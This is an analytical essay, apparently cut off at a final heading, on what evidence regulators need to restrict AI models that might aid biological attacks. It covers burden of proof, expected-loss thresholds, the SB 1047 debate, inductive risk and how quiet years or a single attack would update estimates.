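# Evidence standards for regulating catastrophic misuse risks before incidents occur

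## The problem of regulating a disaster that has not happened

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass death or comparable damage. An engineered epidemic is the usual example, and AI systems that can explain and troubleshoot biological work are now the most disputed new source of that risk. A government that wants to prevent such an event needs evidence to act on, but the record of past harm it would normally rely on barely exists.

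Suppose a company has built an AI model that answers hard virology questions well. The model might help someone start an epidemic, though nobody has yet used it to do so. A regulator can allow the release, restrict it (for example, by requiring safeguards or limiting access to vetted users), or wait for more evidence. Waiting has the same effect as allowing the release if a company may sell its product until somebody shows that it is dangerous. But if the company must first show that the product is safe, waiting restricts the release, and people who would have used the model for vaccine research go without it.

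Incident data are records of harms that have already happened. Road safety rules rely heavily on them, because crashes are frequent and police record them. Ex-ante evidence is what people can learn about a risk before the harm occurs, from tests, trials, models, expert judgement and near misses. Incident data on biological attacks are very scarce. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, put the number of attacks at "less than a couple dozen throughout all of history" in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 article in Transformer. At that time, no attack had involved AI.

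Misuse also differs from accidents because an attacker chooses the time, target and method, looks for the weakest safeguard, and tries something else if it holds. A failure rate measured under last year's safeguards may therefore be a poor guide to the rate under this year's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, covers malicious use and malfunctions in separate sections. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a small example of the difference. Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to its Claude models from countries where the company offers no service, and the operator was back within days. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant harm, but someone who did would have at least as much reason to come back.

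### Standard, burden and measure

Debates about this subject tend to conflate three questions. The first is how strong the evidence must be before a regulator may act, which is the standard of proof. The second is who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and loses if it is inconclusive. The third is what measure the evidence is meant to justify. Requiring a company to run tests is a much smaller intervention than banning its product, so it would be odd to demand the same proof for both.

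Suppose that in a trial of the virology model, people who had the model did slightly better than people who didn't, but chance could explain the difference. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a danger would let the model go on sale, while one that puts it on the developer would keep the model in the laboratory, even if both agree on the science and apply the same standard of proof. Similarly, "there is no proof that this model helps terrorists" can be a true statement and a decent argument against a ban, yet have no bearing on whether the developer should have to test the model.

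Tests can also err in two directions. A false positive is concluding that an effect is present when it is not. A false negative is failing to detect an effect that is present. The trouble is that the "effect" is a benefit in a drug trial and a danger in a misuse test, so the consequences trade places:

| | Drug approval (the effect is a benefit) | Danger testing (the effect is a danger) |
|---|---|---|
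| False positive | A useless drug goes on sale | A harmless tool comes under restrictions |
| False negative | Patients lose a drug that works | A dangerous tool goes out without safeguards |

A false positive in a drug trial can put a useless medicine on the market, so people trained on drug trials learn to be very reluctant to declare an effect. In tests for danger, a false negative is the error that releases a bad product, so the same reluctance lets dangerous tools through.

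Anthropic leaned the other way in 2026, when it found scientists using Claude for biological research with possible weapons applications. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reported that the company could not tell whether the work was legitimate, and chose caution because missing a malicious case could have severe consequences. If every one of those scientists was doing honest work, Anthropic's suspicions were false positives about a danger, and the scientists paid for them. (They had also broken the company's rules on where its models may be used, so the bans did not rest on the biology alone.)

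### What evidence exists before an attack

Expert judgement is the form of ex-ante evidence furthest from real harm. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. This figure is awkward for a regulator because it combines people who see a danger today with people who only expect one. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, gave a similar warning in October 2026. Intelligence officials may know things that they cannot publish, which makes their judgement more valuable but also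 harder to check.

Benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks, at least test the tool itself. By 2023 leading models had near-perfect scores on two common multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge, as Transformer noted. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, then wrote a harder test of the practical troubleshooting that virologists normally learn at the bench. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the expert virologists, which surprised the people who wrote the test. But a benchmark measures what a model can answer, while a regulator wants to know what a malicious person could do with the answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found that models had become better at biology questions but still struggled to carry a design task through from start to finish, EconoTimes reported. The data scientist Stephen Turner, who has spent about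 15 years in and around biodefence, made the gap between scores and real-world risk the main theme of a literature review, which he introduced in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

In a red-team exercise, specialists play the attacker and try to get the model to help them. Unlike a fixed list of questions, they can adapt as they go. Google and Anthropic ran such exercises on Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, models from around the turn of 2026. According to Transformer, models in general sped up experts' research but confused novices, because they flattered users, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgement. These findings help show who gains from the tool. But red-teamers are few and already skilled, and a plan they extract from a model is some way short of a weapon.

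Uplift is how much a tool increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with what was already available. An uplift trial measures this directly, in a controlled experiment that compares people who have the tool with people who do not. Participants carry out harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, sometimes in a laboratory. A trial with 153 novices found no significant help from the large language models (LLMs) of mid-2025. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) traced part of that result to wrong advice from the models, a problem on which newer models have improved.

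Precursor events (foiled plots, near misses and suspicious patterns of use) are the evidence closest to harm. They matter because, as Anthropic acknowledged, tests can show that a model has a capability but not that anyone would use it to develop biological weapons. The company published five cases that it had disrupted on its own platform between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved research on making viruses more dangerous, and others involved toxins.

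Real events are hard to interpret, though, because biology is dual use. The same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon, and a scientist's stated purpose does not settle which. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to make biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Readers of Anthropic's five cases disagreed about what they showed. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed them before publication, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. Anthropic took them as evidence that state-linked groups doing dual-use research routinely get around its access controls, but explicitly not as evidence of an imminent threat. Anthropic's narrower reading seems safer, because when the company swept 30 days of activity associated with adversarial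 state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Evidence does not always get better as it gets closer to harm. A benchmark is very different from a real attack, but its conditions are fixed and other researchers can often repeat it. A precursor event did happen in the real world, but it happened only once, and people can argue for years about what it was.

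### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work or that cause harm themselves, but "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it describes the dilemma without choosing a side.

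On biological risk, the paper is fairly confident about what general-purpose AI systems can do. They can give detailed information relevant to weapons development, tailor it to the user and help when a procedure goes wrong. They match or beat experts on many benchmarks of relevant knowledge. The paper is much less certain about what these capabilities mean in practice. Some experts argue that most novices would still be stopped by the difficulty of getting equipment and regulated materials and then carrying out complex procedures. Others think the models have already made weapons development somewhat easier than it is with internet access alone. Experts also disagree about whether the models mainly enable beginners or speed up people who already have the skills.

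The uplift evidence available to Bengio and colleagues, whose sources end in December 2025, was mixed. Earlier studies had found small effects or none, but their participants were few and may not have resembled real attackers. A more recent study found that models without safeguards helped substantially on stand-in tasks. Better studies are expensive, and a realistic experiment in weapons development could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones. Governments classify much of the relevant data, and developers withhold some results because publishing them might itself be dangerous. Most evaluations also test one tool at a time, although an attacker could combine several. Bengio and colleagues cannot say whether the evaluations understate or overstate the risk.

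Several developers nonetheless acted in 2025. OpenAI switched on extra safeguards for its GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent systems as a "precautionary approach", while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" of the danger. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed its capability threshold, the stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards. By treating an inconclusive result as a reason for safeguards, the companies put the burden of proof on themselves. The uncertainty has since extended from whether models can help novices to whether they can help experts. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models had clearly been well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous research, but that it could not give the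 same assurance about its current models.

### The dispute over SB 1047

California had already debated most of this in 2024 over Senate Bill 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the capability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps to address any such capability they found. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have had to be able to turn off models under their direct control and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

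Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported rules against "demonstrable" risks such as misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. But she wrote that the bill was aimed at "hypothetical" risks, and that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had led to mass casualties or weapons. A separate letter to the speaker of the state assembly, also on the committee Democrats' website, criticised a focus on "speculative misuse".

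Lofgren called a risk demonstrable when it was "already a problem in our communities". Catastrophic misuse can pass that test only after a catastrophe, although she did not write that people must die before a legislature may act. Transformer remarked during the dispute that ideally nobody will ever have that evidence. Lofgren's letter also contained a better argument, about the bill itself. The bill attached liability to unfinished guidance, and developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm that a model might cause critical harm. Someone who accepts that the danger is real could still think this a poor way to make law.

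Wiener answered both points four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). As evidence of the danger, he cited experts who had tested the models, statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that weapons-related capabilities were a potential threat, and concern from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nearly all of this was expert judgement, supported by a little early testing, so his phrase "substantial evidence" was generous. His defence of the measure was stronger. He pointed out that the bill required no licence or government approval before release, and mostly obliged developers to run tests that the largest of them had already promised to run. He also argued that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never legislate.

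Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected the demand that harm be observed before regulating, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He also said that any framework must rest on "empirical evidence and science", but not how much evidence would be enough or who should produce it. His main objection was that a rule covering only large, expensive models could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. Later figures on biological tools give this objection some support. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. But the veto also blocked a duty to test the largest models, which would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted.

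Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated that any framework should be "based on empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). In a statement on the California State Senate's website, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom asked a group of researchers led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a vocal opponent of the bill, to propose new guardrails. The state legislature later passed a successor, SB 53, and this time supporters said that producing evidence was one of the law's purposes. Jessica Newman, who studies AI risk management at the University of California, Berkeley, said in a California State Senate press release that the law would yield public information to help "surface signs of threats in a timely manner".

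## How the costs of error set the standard of proof

Newsom asked for empirical evidence without saying how much. The amount needed depends on how much harm would come from regulating unnecessarily and from failing to regulate when needed, and a simple calculation comparing the two gives a first answer.

### A threshold for action

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to require one measure against one kind of attack. If the regulator does nothing, the attack has probability p of happening in the coming year and would cause harm L. The measure costs C a year and reduces p by a fraction e, so an e of 50% halves the chance of an attack.

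Doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L, which is the harm weighted by its probability. With the measure in place, the probability falls to p × (1 − e), but society pays C whether or not anyone attacks, so the expected loss is C + p × (1 − e) × L. The regulator does better by acting if that sum is smaller than p × L, which simplifies to:

p × e × L > C

The left side is the harm that the measure can be expected to prevent. Dividing both sides by e × L gives the probability at which the measure just pays for itself:

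p* = C / (e × L)

Suppose an attack would kill one million people, and a measure that halves its probability has a yearly cost that the government values at 500 deaths. (Some of that cost might be actual deaths and the rest money or lost research, converted at whatever rate the government uses.) Then p* is 500 / (0.5 × 1,000,000), or 0.1% a year. At that probability the attack kills 1,000 people a year on average, and the measure saves 500 of them, which is exactly what it costs. These numbers are invented, and changing them one or two at a time moves the threshold a long way:

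| | C (deaths a year) | e | L (deaths) | p* (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500 | 50% | 1 million | 0.1% |
| Worse attack | 500 | 50% | 10 million | 0.01% |
| Smaller attack | 500 | 50% | 100,000 | 1% |
| Cheap measure | 5 | 50% | 1 million | 0.001% |
| Weak measure | 500 | 5% | 1 million | 1% |
| Weak and costly measure | 5,000 | 5% | 1 million | 10% |

The cheap measure and the weak, costly one address the same attack, but their thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. To justify the costly one, a regulator would need to expect an attack with a million deaths about once a decade. If C exceeds e × L, the threshold is above 100% and no evidence could justify the measure.

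In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is right about L, but C and e matter just as much, so a risk can deserve to be taken seriously without justifying every measure against it.

The underlying rule, to choose the act with the better expected result, long predates AI. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, called it the Bayes criterion and applied it to a skater wondering whether the ice will hold. Unlike the skater, a regulator can often choose a smaller measure. Some people think the rule takes disasters too lightly, and that one chance in a thousand of a million deaths is worse than a thousand certain deaths. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that these people and those who accept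 the rule can agree that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss. People who are especially averse to disaster should therefore act at a lower probability than p*.

So far p has been the probability of an attack, but tests usually address a narrower question, such as whether a model is dangerous. Suppose that a dangerous virology model would add one percentage point to the yearly probability of the million-death attack, and a harmless one would add none. If the regulator is 10% sure that the model is dangerous, the added probability is 0.1% a year, which is the threshold in the original example. So the regulator should require the safeguard even though the model is probably harmless. If the safeguard caused 50 deaths a year, being 1% sure would be enough. If it caused 5,000, requiring it would break even only if the regulator were certain that the model was dangerous.

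### Why criminal and civil trials differ

Courts already set the standard of proof according to how harmful a mistake would be. In 1967 a New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge admitted that the evidence might not prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, but state law required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the theft was more likely than not. The boy could have spent six years in a training school. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *In re Winship* (1970). Justice John Harlan wrote in a separate opinion that a lax standard leads to more convictions of innocent people and a strict one to more acquittals of guilty people, so the choice between them should "reflect an assessment of the comparative social disutility of each". In a civil suit over money, a mistake in favour of either side is about equally bad,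 but in a criminal trial Harlan thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

Harlan gave no numbers, but his reasoning implies that if a wrongful conviction is k times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above k / (k + 1). That threshold is 50%, the civil standard, when the two errors are equally bad, and 91% when a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad.

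The same formula applies to the virology model, but there a false negative does more harm than a false positive. A false positive about the danger leads to 500 deaths a year from a needless safeguard. A false negative results in a net 4,500, because the safeguard would have prevented 5,000 expected deaths and led to 500. So k is one ninth and the standard of proof is 10%, as before. Emergency rooms also use a low standard of proof. In a passage that Price quotes, the philosopher Heather Douglas observes that they accept a great many false positives in order to miss as few heart attacks as possible.

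However, trials usually concern what somebody has already done, while a regulator has to predict. The closest legal parallel may be the U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979), about a man whom Texas had confined indefinitely in a mental hospital. He accepted that he was ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous. The court held that a preponderance of the evidence was too little to justify taking away his liberty. It also declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. That standard suits "specific, knowable facts", and psychiatrists might never be able to meet it when predicting dangerousness. The court chose an intermediate standard, often called "clear and convincing" evidence, and noted that doctors and relatives would have continuing chances to correct a mistaken confinement.

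Two parts of that reasoning also apply to misuse. A standard that no prediction can meet would prevent a regulator from ever acting before an incident, and a measure that the regulator can easily reverse needs less proof than a permanent one. The level of proof the court required applies less well. The court set it high because a person stood to lose his freedom, and a company that has to add a safeguard to its product loses much less.

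### Inductive risk

Someone has to supply the probability that all these formulas require. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't just report the probability and leave weighing the consequences of error to politicians. He assumed that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be. He concluded that scientists make value judgements in the course of doing science, and not just when they choose a topic or vote.

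Rudner's example was a drug with a toxic ingredient. People would want much more confidence before accepting that the dose is not lethal than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question that way. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965.

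Jeffrey disputed the first premise. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That evidence may be strong enough for a vet to give the vaccine to monkeys but too weak for a doctor to give it to children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify the use. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects it will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give both the same probability that the vaccine is free of live virus and let each decide. Likewise, a single verdict that "this model is safe" can't serve both a company that wants to offer the model to 50 vetted laboratories and one that wants to let anyone download it.

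Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also conceded that his account looked nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks state laws without giving their probabilities.

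For a regulator, the more damaging reply to Jeffrey is Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argued that scientists run inductive risks long before they have a result to report. One such risk comes from choosing the significance level, which sets how large a difference must be before researchers stop attributing it to chance. In a test for danger, a stricter level produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. Only a better or bigger study reduces both, and a two-year cancer study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

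Her main case was a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists examined the study's slides of rat livers in 1978, again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 for the paper industry, and each group counted a different number of tumours. The seven experts in the 1990 group could not agree on some slides and settled those by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading. Dioxin looks safer when a pathologist calls every borderline slide harmless than when he or she calls them all cancerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally prevent bias, but the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so an expert could recognise those slides.

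Douglas agrees with Hempel that values have no place in deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. But she argues that someone has to decide what to do with the borderline slides, and a politician who receives only the final probability can't revisit that decision. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele also defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, although she accepts that his critics rightly faulted his original argument.

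Jeffrey's division of labour still seems a good aim, since a regulator answers to the public for the costs of error and a laboratory mostly doesn't. But it works only if scientists report how their estimate changes when they treat the doubtful cases differently. If the estimated chance of danger from a misuse test is 2% when those cases are treated one way and 15% when they are treated another, a regulator with a 10% threshold needs to see both figures.

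### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that some probability estimates of this kind should not be used in policy at all. They were writing about human extinction caused by AI, not misuse, but their argument would also count against any threshold that needs a value for p.

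Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to point to similar past cases, as an insurer does with drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the risk from asteroids, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third is personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction by 2100. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts still put it at 12% or more, while a quarter of the expert forecasters put it close to zero.

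Track records don't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster was worse than a perfect one. They also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

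In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published in Lawfare, the law professor Tokson (2024) replied that this principle would invalidate a large part of existing law. Governments already regulate risks from climate change and pandemics that nobody can quantify precisely. He also thinks that forecasters can break an unprecedented event into parts that have precedents, estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results. This helps less than it seems to, because the errors multiply too. If three estimates could each be wrong by a factor of five, their product could be wrong by a factor of 125.

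Tokson also proposes "maximin", choosing the policy with the best worst case. Jeffrey had considered essentially the same rule and found it too pessimistic as a general policy, since it treats nature as an intelligent enemy. Misuse may involve an actual enemy, so the rule makes some sense for comparing safeguards that an attacker will probe for weaknesses. But a regulator can't use it to determine whether such an attacker exists. Tokson reserves it for "nontrivial" risks, and deciding which risks are trivial requires at least a rough estimate of their probability.

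A better reply is that applying the threshold requires knowing only whether p is above or below p*, not p itself. Suppose that experts' estimates for the million-death attack run from 0.002% to 2% a year, a thousandfold range. Even the lowest estimate justifies the cheap measure in the table, and even the highest fails to justify the weak, costly one, so the dispute matters only for measures in between. Price's account of the space shuttle *Challenger* describes a similar case. NASA managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The managers launched despite engineers' warnings that the cold could destroy the shuttle, and seven people died. Nobody had to resolve the disagreement over the risk to see that, given those warnings, waiting for warmer weather was a small sacrifice.

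Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position when they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates. But they also want those policies to be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. That requirement is too strict, because it would rule out a safeguard that causes five deaths a year even when every expert in the example considers the attack it guards against likely enough to justify it.

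It would also help if experts said how much of a probability estimate reflects evidence and how much reflects ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting two figures instead of one probability. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and "plausibility" is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Someone who says 25% might have a belief of 25% and a plausibility of 25%, which leaves no room for ignorance. Or they might have a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, which means they know almost nothing. In the second case, the 25% is a poor basis for an expensive ban, though it may be a good reason to pay for more tests.

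The objection therefore remains strong against burdensome measures that rest on one contested number, but is weak against measures that impose little burden. It should apply less to misuse than to extinction, because researchers can test some of the steps towards an attack and study past plots.

### Would tiny probabilities of vast harms decide everything?

As L grows, p* shrinks towards zero. If an attack could kill all eight billion people, the original measure would be worthwhile at a probability of one in eight million. If L also includes a quadrillion future people, one in a trillion is enough. Anyone could then justify almost any restriction by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slim chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning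 behind the view that AI extinction should be society's top priority.

Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. A regulator using the formula needs grounds for a value of e as well as p, and for an arbitrary threat there is no reason to think that a measure would reduce the danger rather than increase it. Price admits that the objection is reasonable and that any practical answer must rely on expert judgement about which threats are credible. He adds that the objection does not apply to the current debate about AI, where experts give probabilities that are far from tiny.

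These replies are enough for invented threats and for the million-death example, where the threshold is one in a thousand, but not for a credible mechanism with a minute probability and astronomical stakes. A regulator could respond by counting only people now alive and ignoring probabilities too small for any evidence to distinguish from zero. Those limits seem sensible, but they are ad hoc because they don't follow from the formula. The objection remains strong against any case for restriction that depends on multiplying a guessed probability by all future lives.

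### What if the estimate rests on a mistake?

Reassuring numbers can be unreliable too. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Call that reported figure r. Let f be the chance that the argument is flawed, and q the probability of the catastrophe in that case. A regulator actually needs the overall probability, which combines the two cases:

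p = (1 − f) × r + f × q

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, a low estimate. Journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, according to one statistical model.

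Particle colliders gave Ord and colleagues their main test case. A US collider ran for five years on a safety argument that relied partly on the Earth's long survival. Two researchers then noticed that anyone alive would find that their planet had survived, even in a universe where planets are often destroyed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. It is hard to believe that any human reasoning is that reliable.

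The same correction can reverse a decision about misuse. Suppose a developer reports that the yearly probability of the million-death attack is one in 100,000, well below the 0.1% threshold. If there is a 5% chance that the report is badly wrong, and the probability would be 2% in that case, the overall probability is just over 0.1%, nearly all of it from the possibility of error.

An error in a risk analysis can also mean that the risk is lower than reported. This hardly matters for a very low estimate, which can't fall much further, but an alarming estimate could be far too high. A regulator who discounts reassuring reports for possible errors should therefore discount alarming ones as well. Ord and colleagues suggest seeking independent arguments for the same conclusion, so that one can fail without the others, and having one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate it.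 The possibility of overestimation does not undermine the threshold, but it is a strong objection to anyone, whether developer or critic, who treats a single analysis as settling the matter.

### Restrictions that cost lives

Safeguards can also cause deaths by delaying medicine. Suppose that each year the measure in the original example delays a new treatment, one that would save 10,000 lives a year, by three months. That adds 2,500 deaths to the original 500 a year and raises the threshold p* from 0.1% to 0.6%. If the delayed work includes vaccines against the epidemic the regulator fears, e also falls. With e at 20%, p* rises to 1.5%, fifteen times its original value.

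Some of the damage from a rule comes from discouraging research it doesn't forbid. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2011) treats the strength of evidence required for legal liability as a trade-off between deterring harmful acts and "chilling" harmless ones, which people give up for fear of being penalised by mistake. For example, a university that isn't sure whether a rule covers its virologists may keep them away from the model.

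The best reply is to design the measure better. If vetted scientists keep their access and the delay shrinks to a week, the measure causes about 190 extra deaths a year, and the threshold drops back to about 0.14%, provided the narrower measure still halves the risk. It might not, because some of the people Anthropic banned in 2026 were working scientists.

This objection remains the strongest of the four against broad restrictions, because deaths from delayed treatments belong in C and may be its largest part. These deaths are easy to leave out because death certificates don't record that a treatment arrived three months late. Estimates of C therefore need the same scrutiny as estimates of p, and a developer who opposes a safeguard on these grounds should be able to say which research it would delay and for roughly how long.

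## What years without an attack show

No attacker has ever started an epidemic that killed anywhere near a million people. That record is evidence against a high p, and it rules out some of the more alarming estimates. How many lower estimates it also rules out depends on how long the record is compared with how rare the attack would be.

### The rule of three

If an attack has probability p each year, independently of other years, the probability of n years without an attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long period without an attack is therefore unlikely if p is high. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that gives the observed record less than a 5% chance, so the highest value not rejected satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this value is close to 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three, which states that after n trials with no event, the 95% upper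 bound on the event's probability is about 3/n.

Doctors use the rule of three for side effects. If 300 patients take a new drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

Thirty years without an attack give an upper bound of 3/30, or 10% a year (the exact figure is 9.5%). That is evidence against expecting a catastrophic attack about once a decade, but hardly any evidence against lower estimates. Of the hypothetical measures in the earlier table, only the weak and costly one had a threshold as high as 10%, so it is the only one that 30 years without an attack could help a regulator reject. Ruling out the original example's 0.1% threshold would take about 3,000 years without an attack.

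It is also easy to misuse the bound to overstate the risk. Thirty years without an attack are compatible with an annual rate of 5% and with one of 0.001%. If someone warns on this basis that the risk "could be as high as 10% a year", that figure reflects the shortness of the record and is not evidence that the risk is high.

### One attack against two centuries of quiet

Whether a longer wait would show that AI had increased the risk depends on how much AI raises the yearly probability of an attack. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated that the yearly probability of a lone attacker or very small group starting an epidemic is 0.15% at present, and would be 1.05% if AI systems could coach people through the laboratory work and planning.

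Treat the two figures as rival hypotheses, and imagine a regulator who begins undecided, at 50:50. Ten years then pass without an attack. The lower rate gave that outcome a probability of 98.5%, and the higher rate gave it 90%. Bayes' theorem weights each hypothesis by how strongly it predicted what happened, so the regulator's belief in the higher rate becomes:

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.985) ≈ 48%

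A decade of waiting has moved the regulator by two percentage points. Longer waits do better, but slowly:

| What happens | Probability at 0.15% a year | Probability at 1.05% a year | Belief in the higher rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 quiet years | 98.5% | 90% | 48% |
| 30 quiet years | 96% | 73% | 43% |
| 100 quiet years | 86% | 35% | 29% |
| An attack in a single year | 0.15% | 1.05% | 87.5% |

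An attack is seven times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one, so a single attack would raise the undecided regulator's confidence in the higher rate from 50% to 87.5%. It would take about 215 years without an attack to cancel that shift. If each attack killed a million people, the two rates would differ by 9,000 expected deaths a year, but only an attack could quickly show which rate is right.

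(In practice an attack would teach more than the bare fact that it happened. Investigators might find that the attacker had relied on a chatbot throughout, or that he was a trained virologist who never opened one. The second finding would make the attack much weaker evidence about AI.)

### What limited the known attacks

The record contains no catastrophic attacks, but attackers have used biological agents on a smaller scale. The three best-known cases fell short of catastrophe for quite different reasons.

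In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The group hoped to keep voters at home during a county election and did not need a deadlier agent to do that.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, wanted to cause mass death. It had a budget of $1 billion and scientists with doctorates, according to the EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*. In the early 1990s it tried several times to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without killing anyone. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 the cult killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical nerve agent.

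The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Whoever sent the letters plainly had the technical skill to carry out a biological attack. But anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the letters told some recipients to take penicillin, so the sender was probably not trying to kill as many people as possible.

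A catastrophe would require Aum's intentions and the letter-writer's skill, and no known attacker has had both. AI matters to the argument because it might give a murderous group some of the skill it lacks, though it is unlikely to give a skilled scientist murderous intentions.

### Why the past may be the wrong sample

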